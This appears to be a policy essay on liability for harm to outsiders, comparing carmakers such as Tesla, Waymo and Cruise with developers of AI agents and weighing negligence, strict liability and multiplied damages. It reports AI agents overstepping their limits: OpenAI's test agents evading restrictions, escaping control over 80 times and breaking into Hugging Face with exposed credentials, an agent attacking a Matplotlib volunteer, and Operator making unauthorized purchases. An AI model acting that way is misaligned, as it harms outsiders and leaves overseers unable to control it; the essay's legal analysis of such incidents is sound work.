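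The missing figure for the cost of monitoring would also help to explain the failure. If the investigation's computing is valued at $4 million to $15 million, the same invented probabilities imply that monitoring would have saved OpenAI an expected $320,000 to $1.2 million in investigation costs, and more once delays to its research are included. If monitoring cost less than OpenAI's expected savings, the company neglected its own interests, which suggests ignorance or poor management. If it cost more than that, but less than the combined savings to OpenAI and outsiders, a well-informed company that ignored outsiders would have made the same choice.

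## Cars and the people outside them

Carmakers have also had to weigh strangers' losses against their own, and decades of police reports record the results. A car protects its buyers but endangers people who had no say in its design, so the industry is a test of whether manufacturers look after buyers better than strangers.

### What crash ratings reward

American car buyers can easily compare how well cars protect the people inside them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, crash-tests new models, checks how easily they roll over and awards up to five stars, which appear on the window sticker. A carmaker that strengthens its cabins can therefore expect to sell more cars. The ratings do not cover pedestrian safety.

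Euro NCAP, a European car-testing body backed by governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, has tested pedestrian protection since 1997 and has counted it towards each car's overall star rating since 2009. Buyers who want a five-star car for their own safety therefore also get one that is less dangerous to pedestrians. Euro NCAP reorganised its scoring in 2026 but kept its pedestrian impact tests. European law has also required new models since 2005 to pass tests in which dummy heads and legs strike the front of the car.

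American regulators have moved more slowly. In 2024 NHTSA proposed a standard to limit head injuries from a car's hood, but it had not adopted it by the end of 2025. The agency also planned to tell buyers which 2026 models passed a pedestrian impact test, then postponed this to 2027 models. In a 2024 rule, it gave carmakers until September 2029 to fit automatic brakes that respond to pedestrians.

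The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, acted sooner and has required such brakes for its top awards since 2020. Insurers pay when their customers injure strangers, so they have a financial reason to care about pedestrians that carmakers mostly lack.

### Heavier and taller vehicles

A heavier vehicle protects its own occupants better but is more dangerous to the people it hits. Anderson and Auffhammer (2014), in *Pounds That Kill*, measured the danger to people in other vehicles using police reports on 4.8 million collisions in eight states, according to NBER's *Vehicle Weight and Automotive Fatalities*. They held the struck vehicle's weight constant and used three statistical methods to account for other differences between crashes. Being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raised the risk of death by 40% to 50%.

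"Pounds That Kill" puts the total cost that drivers impose on others through accidents at $136 billion a year, equivalent to a fuel tax of $0.97 a gallon. Heavy vehicles account for only part of that. The paper's 2011 working version attributed about 27 cents of its $1.08-a-gallon total to the weight that American vehicles had gained since 1989. The dollar figures depend on the value placed on a life, and people who choose heavy vehicles may drive differently in ways that police reports miss.

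Drivers can respond to heavy vehicles on the road by buying one too, which passes the danger on to someone else, but pedestrians can't. Tyndall (2024), in *The Effect of Front-end Vehicle Height on Pedestrian Death Risk*, matched US crash records with vehicle dimensions and controlled for the circumstances of each crash. A front end 10 centimetres higher was associated with a 22% higher risk that a struck pedestrian would die. About 9.1% of struck pedestrians die, according to Streetsblog (2024), so a 22% increase means roughly two more deaths for every hundred people hit.

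Tyndall estimates that capping front ends at 1.25 metres, about the height of a Honda CR-V, would save 509 pedestrians a year. That is about 7% of the roughly 7,500 killed in 2022, so most of these deaths have other causes. The estimate assumes that height itself causes the extra deaths, but tall vehicles also differ from low ones in weight and shape. *The association between passenger-vehicle front-end profiles and pedestrian injury severity* (Hu, Monfort and Cicchino, 2024) found a similar pattern in 17,897 crashes. Vehicles with hoods more than 40 inches high were about 45% more likely to kill the pedestrian than those with low, sloping fronts.

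An earlier study by Tyndall, *Pedestrian Deaths and Large Vehicles* (2021), compared metropolitan areas where large vehicles had spread at different rates. It estimated that about 1,100 fewer pedestrians would have died between 2000 and 2019 if buyers had chosen cars instead of the additional SUVs. It found no evidence that larger vehicles made motorists safer overall.

This evidence fits the view that carmakers give customers what they want and leave strangers to bear some of the harm. It doesn't prove that carmakers take too little care, because buyers value size for reasons besides safety, and none of these studies measures what buyers would lose from a lower hood. The driver, rather than the carmaker, usually has to compensate an injured pedestrian, so a dangerous front end costs the carmaker money only if it puts buyers off.

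### A bystander's case against Tesla

A carmaker may have to pay more when its software does some of the driving. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot near his home in Key Largo, Florida. The system steers and controls speed but needs an attentive driver. It had limited the car to 45 miles an hour, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and had reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

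The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not sound an alarm or brake, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the automatic brakes. McGee accepted that watching the road was his job, but he had believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle.

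Tesla had recorded evidence that McGee was misusing Autopilot, but it did not significantly restrict his use. In three months, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention, and he often got it back by pulling over and shifting into park, then into drive. Tesla stated in its manual that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let him use it on a two-lane county road.

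The victims' lawyers named three precautions Tesla could have taken: blocking Autopilot on unsuitable roads, monitoring the driver with a camera, and braking for hazards outside the lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, replies that these were not standard in 2019 and that such braking can stop a car when there is no hazard and cause a rear-end collision. One of the victims' experts also proposed locking inattentive drivers out of Autopilot for longer, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. That was probably the cheapest option, and the Chamber's objection to braking doesn't apply to it.

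Tesla turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). In August 2025 the jury valued the victims' losses at about $129 million and put 67% of the fault on McGee, who had already settled with the victims, and 33% on Tesla. Tesla's share came to $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

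The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce lists the appeal as pending. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the losses, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, wants no punitive damages, or at most an amount equal to that share. The choice greatly affects the incentive to prevent harm. The last column of the table shows how much the developer in the running example would spend on care if it always bore the same proportion of the harm as Tesla.

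| Result of the appeal | Tesla pays | Share of the victims' $129m loss | Care in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | $243m | 188% | $8m |
| Punitive damages cut to three times Tesla's share | $170m | 132% | $5m |
| Punitive damages cut to the same amount as Tesla's share | $85m | 66% | $5m |
| No punitive damages | $43m | 33% | $2m |
| Tesla wins outright | $0 | 0% | $0 |

On these numbers, the full verdict would lead the developer to spend more on care than the $5 million that is best for society. But that assumes every victim sues and wins as much. If only half did, the developer would bear 94% of the harm on average and would spend the right amount. Nobody outside Tesla can calculate the real average, because Tesla usually settles such cases on confidential terms. It did so in September 2026 over a driver who died when his car hit a parked fire truck, as Lambert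 (2026) reported in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*.

The case shows that a stranger can win damages from the maker of an automated system even when the maker's customer was mostly to blame, but also how hard that can be. Tesla is still contesting the award more than seven years after the crash. The victims also needed crash data that Tesla had told them did not exist. An independent researcher recovered it, and the judge penalised Tesla for "willful" violations, Electrek reports.

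It is unclear whether the verdict has made Tesla more careful. Tesla had already made changes before the trial. It began monitoring drivers with a cabin camera in 2021, and after a federal investigation, it recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's warnings.

### Waymo and its own fleet

When a Waymo taxi hits someone, Waymo cannot blame a human driver. The company, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, develops the driving software and runs the taxi service, so the injured person can claim against it directly.

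Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) covers joint research with the reinsurer Swiss Re on 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo faced nine property damage claims and two injury claims over that distance, and both injury claims were still open. From Swiss Re's records of more than 500,000 claims, the researchers estimated that human drivers would have faced 78 property damage claims and 26 injury claims. Waymo also had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent cars with modern safety features.

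Such comparisons depend on knowing how far the human drivers travelled. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) points out that an earlier study by the two companies relied on estimates of annual mileage, which may be inaccurate. But the error in those estimates would have to be enormous to explain a 90% gap.

Waymo also publishes its own analysis of the crashes it must report to NHTSA. Over 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, it counted 82% fewer crashes causing injury than it would expect from human drivers on similar streets, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. Waymo takes the human figures from police reports and adjusts them for the many minor injuries those reports miss. The comparison excludes freeways, and it covers too few miles to show much about deaths alone, since average American drivers would kill only about three people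 over that distance.

Pedestrians seem to have gained more than other people from Waymo's driving, whereas one might expect them to have gained less if Waymo neglected strangers. Waymo counted seven crashes that injured pedestrians, where it would have expected 93 from human drivers, a reduction of 93%. Waymo may not be favouring pedestrians, because front-to-rear collisions, which fell by only 48%, pull down the overall figure. But there is no sign here of the pattern that tall hoods suggest.

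Waymo pays for the harm it does, but ordinary liability claims look too small to explain so much care. If an injury claim costs $30,000, roughly the American average, avoiding 24 of them saved Waymo about $720,000, and the company has raised billions of dollars from investors. Fear of juries may matter, since they could award far more against a large company than against an ordinary driver. Waymo's need to win over passengers and keep its permits may also matter, as may the fact that its software doesn't get drunk or look at a phone.

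The permits are a real constraint. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways after three of its cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 and another was involved in an incident with highway patrol vehicles. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and repairs. The department called the problem an imminent hazard, although Waymo said nobody had been hurt. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, which affected five of its service areas. Carscoops reported that by the end of November Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of them before it had a fix.

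There was no injury here for a court to compensate, but the regulator could act on near misses.

### Cruise

Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, lost its permits over an accident in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's staff played video of the accident to officials but did not explain that the car had dragged her.

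California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, partly because it believed the company had withheld information. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and about a quarter of its staff. General Motors cut Cruise's budget for 2024 by around $1 billion, then stopped funding robotaxis in December 2024, having spent more than $10 billion on them.

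Cruise reportedly paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million. Its fines and penalties to state and federal authorities came to only about $2.1 million. Cruise was hurt more by losing its permission to operate and General Motors' confidence. General Motors also blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding, however, so the accident can't account for the whole loss.

Much of Cruise's punishment was for what it failed to tell regulators. This gives other companies a strong reason to report an accident fully once officials know about it. It is less certain that they would report an accident nobody else had noticed.

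### How far software agents resemble cars

A developer that sells an agent to a shop is like Tesla. It can tell customers to supervise the agent, but it may know from its records that some of them don't. A developer running its own tests is closer to Waymo, because it has no customer to share the blame. With both cars and agents, many copies of the same software can repeat a mistake, as when three Waymo cars drove into the same road closure.

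Victims of car accidents can trace the harm much more easily than victims of AI agents. A crash leaves wreckage and usually a number plate, and companies running driverless cars must report even minor collisions. A wholesaler whose order page goes down may not know that an agent was involved. Even in the Tesla case, where everyone knew which car had crashed, the victims struggled to get the data.

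Car accidents also cause physical injuries, which courts are used to valuing and compensating. The known harms from software agents are mostly financial, and a victim may get nothing for a financial loss even after proving who caused it.

Nearly every American state requires drivers to have liability insurance, and California requires companies with driverless cars to show that they can pay $5 million in damages. Developers of software agents face no general requirement of this kind. A start-up can release an agent that might do $200 million of harm without showing that it could pay for any of it.

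Firms building AI agents also don't need a permit. California could take Waymo off the freeway before anyone was hurt, and it would not let Waymo back until the company showed that it had fixed the problem. OpenAI didn't need anyone's permission to resume its cyber tests after the July 4 warning.

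## What harmed third parties can recover today

Developers don't need a permit to test or sell AI agents, so their legal reason to protect outsiders comes mostly from what victims could make them pay after being harmed. The Trump administration prefers this arrangement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, think existing liability law would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). President Trump has added that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

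Existing law can give firms a reason to prevent harm only if victims can win. The wholesaler that lost a private price list and a day of online orders to a furniture shop's agent would have to find out whose agent it was, show that the shop or the developer owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and prove that the breach caused the harm. It would also need a kind of loss that courts compensate and a defendant able to pay.

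### Finding the agent and its operator

The wholesaler's server logs would show an internet address and the login the agent used. If the agent had not identified itself, the wholesaler could sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to make the hosting company disclose who had rented the machine at that address. That takes months and may lead to the wrong person. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents worked partly from a program belonging to a Modal customer who had nothing to do with the test.

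The wholesaler would also need records of what the agent did and how the developer tested it. Plaintiffs can demand these records once a case is under way, but even a state government can struggle to get them. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

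### Duty and breach

California law holds people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, as the state's Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis of a 2025 AI bill. If the agent had switched off the wholesaler's fire alarm and a worker had suffered burns, the worker would have little trouble showing a duty of care. Ramakrishnan considers ordinary negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

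Product liability can be stricter. A manufacturer sometimes has to pay for harm caused by a defect, no matter how careful it was, and the law protects bystanders as well as buyers. But no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Ramakrishnan also notes that a manufacturer is liable only for products it has sold or distributed. Most of the known break-ins of 2026 came from internal tests, so product liability would not cover them.

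Some courts also ask whether a product was as safe as its buyer would expect, a test that does little to help a stranger harmed by the product. After a bomber turned fertiliser into a weapon, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against the manufacturer because the victim could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. Similarly, an agent that opens a locked price list may be as safe as the shopkeeper who bought it expects.

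To show breach, the victim has to prove that the defendant took less care than a reasonable firm would have. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, describes a common test, under which a firm is liable only if prevention would have cost less than the expected harm. In the running example, a developer that spent $2 million would fail this test, because another $3 million would have prevented $6 million of expected harm. But the wholesaler would need evidence of how likely the harm was with and without the extra spending, which even the developer may not know. Herbosch adds that victims may be unable to tell careless development from the ordinary flaws of a good system.

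Ramakrishnan expects victims to find enough evidence of carelessness when a model has behaved outrageously. But finding it is expensive, which lowers the settlement they can get and may deter them from suing. Victims of the July attack would have an easier time than most because OpenAI has published a detailed account of the warnings its staff received.

### Causation

Next, the victim must prove that the missing care probably caused the accident. In the running example, raising spending on care from $2 million to $5 million cuts the chance of an accident from 5% to 2%. The missing care accounts for three in every five accidents, and a victim who could prove this would recover in full. But if the only precaution that a court thought reasonable would have cut the chance from 5% to 3%, its absence would account for only two in every five accidents, and every victim would lose.

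Herbosch suggests borrowing a rule from medical malpractice. When nobody can tell whether proper treatment would have saved a patient, some courts award the patient's loss multiplied by the probability that the doctor's mistake caused it. Under that rule, the developer in the second case would pay 40% of the loss, or $80 million, after each $200 million accident. With a 5% chance of an accident, it would expect to pay $4 million, which equals the expected harm the precaution would have prevented. The rule would give the developer the right incentive, but courts have mostly limited it to medical cases.

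The defendants could also blame the wholesaler for leaving a password where an agent could find it. California reduces a victim's damages by the victim's own share of the fault. Hugging Face might face a similar argument, since OpenAI's agents started with credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online.

### Pure economic loss

Many claims over AI agents would fail even with perfect evidence, because the victim lost only money. This is called pure economic loss, which is financial loss without injury to a person or damage to property. In negligence cases, American courts usually refuse to compensate it unless the two sides had a contract or some other special relationship. They hold that the defendant had no duty to guard against it.

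Ramakrishnan traces the rule through two cases. In the first, a dry dock carelessly damaged a steamboat's propeller, and a business with a contract to use the boat lost money while it was out of service. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1927 that the business could not recover that money from the dock. In 1931 New York's highest court rejected a claim by a lender that had relied on a careless audit of someone else's accounts. Judges worried that one mistake could otherwise make a firm liable to an unlimited number of people.

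California's Supreme Court applied the same reasoning in 2019. A huge gas leak near Los Angeles had driven thousands of people from their homes, and local businesses sued the gas company over the customers they lost. The court refused to let them recover because the leak had not injured anyone at the businesses or damaged their property.

This leaves a large gap for AI agents, since the harm they have done so far is mostly financial. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that keeps entering a company's online database. It destroys nothing, but the company spends heavily to understand the threat and protect itself. The company has suffered much the same loss as Hugging Face, but tort law offers it no remedy. Ramakrishnan cites a 2003 case that Intel lost against a former employee who had sent mass emails to its staff. California's Supreme Court held that the emails had not damaged Intel's computers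 or stopped them from working properly, so the staff's lost time didn't count.

The wholesaler's order page did stop working, which could count as trespass under the Intel ruling. But trespass requires intent, and neither the shopkeeper nor the developer meant to touch the wholesaler's computers. If the shop kept using the price list after learning how its agent had got it, the wholesaler might have a trade secret claim against the shop, but probably not against the developer.

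Courts sometimes make exceptions and allow claims for purely financial loss. In 2023 New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue the investment bank that had employed the fraudster, emphasising that the bank knew, or should have known from the employee's past behaviour, that he might commit fraud. Ramakrishnan sees some support in that ruling for a similar duty on AI developers. The comparison is fair for OpenAI, whose staff had seen agents evade restrictions since May, but a court would have to accept that training an agent is like supervising an employee.

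People who suffer distress or a damaged reputation face similar limits. Negligence law covers emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, such as seeing a close relative die. Defamation requires a false statement of fact, so the Matplotlib volunteer would have no defamation claim over the parts of the agent's attack that were hostile opinion.

### Collecting the money

In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers. If the day offline cost the wholesaler $50,000 and a contested case with technical experts cost $200,000, the wholesaler would lose money even if it won. The victims of the 2019 Tesla crash had a claim large enough to justify the expense, though Tesla is still appealing.

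In California, a victim can generally collect all of its economic damages from any one liable defendant. If the shop and the developer were both at fault and the shop went bankrupt, the wholesaler could claim the full amount from the developer.

### The hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, covers many losses that negligence law leaves out. Victims who lose at least $5,000 within a year can sue for the cost of investigating a break-in and restoring data, and for revenue lost while a service was down. Hugging Face and the wholesaler both have losses of this kind.

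To win, though, they would have to show that someone entered their computers intentionally, and it is unclear whose intention counts when an agent acts on its own. The shopkeeper wanted cheaper chairs, and the developer wanted to sell a useful product. The agent used the password on purpose, in a sense, but the law does not treat an agent as a person. Ramakrishnan thinks an AI agent can have the kind of intention the Act requires, and that its break-in could conceivably violate the Act if courts took the new step of treating it as capable of breaking the law.

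A developer would be easier to sue if it knew its agents were hacking someone and let them continue, or if it suspected this and deliberately avoided finding out. Carelessness is not enough, and the Act expressly rules out claims for negligent software design. A developer that never looks at its agents' logs may therefore be safer under this law than one whose staff read them and hesitate to intervene.

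### California's ban on blaming the AI

Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", as reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The section took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the section, was thinking of chatbots that had coaxed children into self-harm, according to her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

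Without the section, a developer could argue that the agent's own decision had broken the link between the developer's conduct and the harm, as a stranger's crime sometimes does. The shop could argue the same, and if both arguments succeeded, the wholesaler would have nobody to sue. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the ban on this defense "narrow but targeted".

The section is narrow. The wholesaler must still prove duty, breach, causation and a loss that courts compensate, and it does nothing about pure economic loss. Defendants can still offer evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The developer might argue that nobody would expect an agent shopping for chairs to use a stray password, though each published incident makes that harder to believe. The shop and the developer can also blame each other.

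The section also does not excuse the victim from proving the intent that the hacking law requires. A developer that denies knowing about a break-in is disputing part of the victim's case, which is probably different from blaming the AI.

### The suits against OpenAI

The two main suits over the Hugging Face attack avoid many of these obstacles because neither is an ordinary claim for damages. Hugging Face did not bring either suit. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, filed the first on September 29, 2026, under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs sue to stop an unlawful or unfair business practice but not to claim damages.

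LASST must show that it lost money or property itself, so it argues that it had to divert staff and resources to respond to the attack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. Lotz reports that LASST also accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer fraud law. LASST alleges that OpenAI's agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems, and that employees or officers caused this with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness". LASST is trying to get around the problem of intent, and a ruling on these allegations would matter for many other cases.

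LASST wants an order barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without permission, or causing others to do so, and from unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public. It argues that OpenAI is "externalizing the harms" of its decisions and that this is unfair in itself, a claim close to the economists' argument about externalities. OpenAI has called the suit meritless.

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. OpenAI allegedly admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking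 spree*, reports that Bonta blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

Besides unfair competition, Bonta claims OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning it endangers the community at large. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it works, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the risky practices, according to the complaint and to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

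The size of the penalties would depend on how the court counted violations. California's Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, the maximum would be about $200,000. It would be far higher if the court counted one violation for every Californian OpenAI had misled. An order that delayed OpenAI's research could cost the company more than either penalty.

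Both suits are at an early stage, and no court has tested the allegations. Four non-profits brought a wider case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a complaint dated November 12. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists other outsiders that agents affected, including an Australian government health database and the University of New Mexico's digital library. The non-profits also want an injunction, so winning would not bring these outsiders compensation.

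### The European Union

European law will soon make it easier for some victims to recover. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software and AI systems as products, as the Justice Speakers Institute notes. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and will presume a defect if it refuses. They can also relax the burden of proof where the technology's complexity would make proof excessively difficult.

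Individuals, including bystanders, can claim under the directive, but companies can't. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data. It excludes property that the owner uses only for work, data used for professional purposes, and pure economic loss. Someone could therefore claim if an agent deleted their family photos, but Hugging Face and the wholesaler could not claim. An agent that never leaves the developer's laboratory is probably not on the market, so the directive probably wouldn't cover harm it causes.

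In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help victims who sue for carelessness. Once a victim had proved fault, the directive would have let a court presume that the fault led to the AI's harmful behaviour. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Harmed companies must therefore rely on national laws, which vary widely. The wholesaler might recover its losses under French law, which compensates pure economic loss in principle, but not under German law, which generally does not.

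Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, by up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Based on 2025 revenue, the maximum would be about $390 million for OpenAI and $120 million for Anthropic. Victims would receive none of this money, but fines can still make developers more careful.

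Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, after they disclosed that their agents had hacked other organisations. The Act may not apply. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think its research exemption covers internal tests.

### Whether courts can fill the gaps

In *Untangling AI Liability*, tort scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue that courts can handle many of these cases, often with little or no change to familiar rules, because those rules do not require anyone to look inside an AI system. A court can ask whether the company behaved reasonably, or whether a safer design was available, without knowing why a model did what it did. Abraham and Sharkey would apply different rules to different uses of AI. They also gave an interview in November, titled *Courts Can Address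 AI Harms Before Regulators Do*.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, is more worried. He warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law", as Stanciuc reported. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic has also warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

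The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Abraham and Sharkey draw on self-driving cars and chatbots, which have mostly caused physical injuries or harmed their own users. Courts are already adapting to such cases. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a claim against the chatbot company Character Technologies, which later agreed to settle. Another suit, filed against OpenAI that December, concerns the death of a third party. A man killed his mother, allegedly after a chatbot had supported his delusion that she was plotting against him.

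Weil's warning fits break-ins better, because the hacking law depends on intent and negligence law mostly excludes financial loss. Courts could change the negligence rule, but California's Supreme Court declined to do so in the gas leak case only seven years ago, so companies harmed this year can't count on a different outcome.

### How much of the harm reaches developers

The estimates below cover what developers would have to pay victims, excluding fines and lost business. They are judgements based on the rules above, because hardly any third parties have yet sued over a software agent.

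| Harm to an outsider | How much of it probably reaches the developer |
|---|---|
| Physical injury or property damage from an agent on sale | Most of it, if the victim can identify the agent |
| Physical injury or property damage from an internal test | Perhaps half, because the victim has to prove carelessness |
| Clean-up costs and lost sales after a break-in | Little in the United States; in Europe it depends on the country |
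| An individual's deleted personal data | Little in the United States; much of it in the EU, for products marketed after December 9 |
| Distress or a damaged reputation | Little |
| Small losses spread over many people | Almost none |
| Harm that nobody notices | None |

In the United States, compensation for financial losses probably covers less than a fifth of the harm. That is too little to give the developer in the running example a reason to spend anything on care. Public penalties could make up the difference. A European fine close to the maximum would cost OpenAI more than the full $200 million in harm from the accident in the example.

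## Making developers liable

Congress or the states could make it easier for victims to win lawsuits, so that developers pay for more of the harm their agents cause. They would have to decide whether victims must still prove carelessness and which of the companies and people behind an agent should be liable. Eastland expects the Trump administration's reliance on liability to lead to conflict over who pays.

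### Negligence and strict liability

Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) compares the two rules for injurers who can pay in full. Both lead to the right amount of care, which is $5 million in the running example. A strictly liable developer spends that much because it pays for all the harm it causes. Under negligence, a developer does so because spending only $2 million would expose it to an expected $10 million in damages.

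Courts need to know more to apply negligence than to apply strict liability, because they have to work out how much care was worth taking. If a court mistakenly requires only $2 million of care, the developer spends $2 million, and the total cost to society is $12 million instead of $9 million. If the court requires $8 million, the developer spends that, because spending $5 million would leave it expecting another $4 million in damages, for a total of $9 million. Strict liability avoids both errors because the court doesn't set a standard of care.

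On the other hand, negligence gets developers to take full care at a lower level of wealth than strict liability does. Raising spending on care from $2 million to $5 million costs the developer $3 million under either rule. Under negligence, the extra spending ends its liability, removing a 5% chance of losing everything it owns. That is worth $3 million to a developer with $60 million, so developers with at least that much take full care. Under strict liability, the extra spending only cuts the chance from 5% to 2%, so a developer needs $100 million before the reduction is worth $3 million and it takes full care.

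The same thresholds apply when damages are low for some other reason. If courts awarded victims only $80 million, 40% of their losses, a rich developer would still spend $5 million under negligence but only $2 million under strict liability.

Under a negligence rule, however, the victims of careful firms go uncompensated. In the running example, they bear an expected $4 million of harm. Agents do sometimes cause harm despite a firm's precautions. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how Operator, an early OpenAI agent, spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, despite OpenAI's safeguard against unauthorized purchases. The reporter was a user, but safeguards that protect third parties can fail too.

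Agents are also too cheap for a developer to release when it doesn't have to pay for the harm they cause, which was the main point of Shavell's paper. Suppose a developer could release five agents worth $12 million, $10 million, $8 million, $6 million and $4 million, each with the same costs and risks as the one in the running example. Under strict liability, each agent costs the developer $9 million, so it releases the first two and society gains $4 million. Under negligence, each costs the developer only $5 million, so it releases the first four. The third and fourth agents together cost society $4 million more than they are worth, which cancels the gain from the first two.

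A court could in theory find a firm negligent for releasing so many agents. In practice, judges ask how carefully a firm did something and rarely whether it should have done less of it, because to decide whether a firm should have released fewer agents, they would need to know what each release was worth.

Shavell also found that no ordinary liability rule gives both injurers and victims the right incentive to limit their risky activities. If strict liability compensates victims fully, they have less reason to avoid such activities. Courts can reduce the damages awarded to a wholesaler that left a password exposed, but they won't ask whether it should have put less of its business online. Strict liability is better where limiting the injurer's activity matters more than limiting the victim's. That seems true of AI agents, since a wholesaler can hardly trade without a website. But agents also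 benefit people who don't pay for them, which is a reason for more caution about strict liability.

### Multiplying damages

Higher damages can make up for the accidents that a strictly liable developer never pays for. In *Punitive Damages* (1998), Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell recommend setting damages at the harm divided by the chance that the developer has to pay. If only 35% of accidents lead to payment, damages in the running example are about $571 million, and the developer pays an average of $200 million per accident, which equals the harm.

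This works only if the developer can pay. In this example, the developer must be able to pay about $286 million before higher damages give it enough reason to spend $5 million on care, because 35% of $286 million is about $100 million.

Courts would also need to know how many accidents go uncompensated, including those nobody noticed. Searches like Anthropic's review of its test runs give some idea of this number, but only for developers that conduct them.

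Applying the multiplier to every accident, reported or not, would discourage developers from reporting what they find. Suppose a developer discovers an accident that nobody has traced to it. If it reports the accident, it is certain to pay, so the right award is $200 million, without the multiplier. If it stays silent, it has a 35% chance of paying $571 million, which also averages $200 million. Charging the higher amount only for unreported accidents would therefore leave the developer indifferent between reporting and staying silent, and a small extra penalty for concealment would give it a reason to report. But if it thought the accident had only a 5% chance of being discovered by others, silence would cost it about $29 million on average, and it would probably not report.

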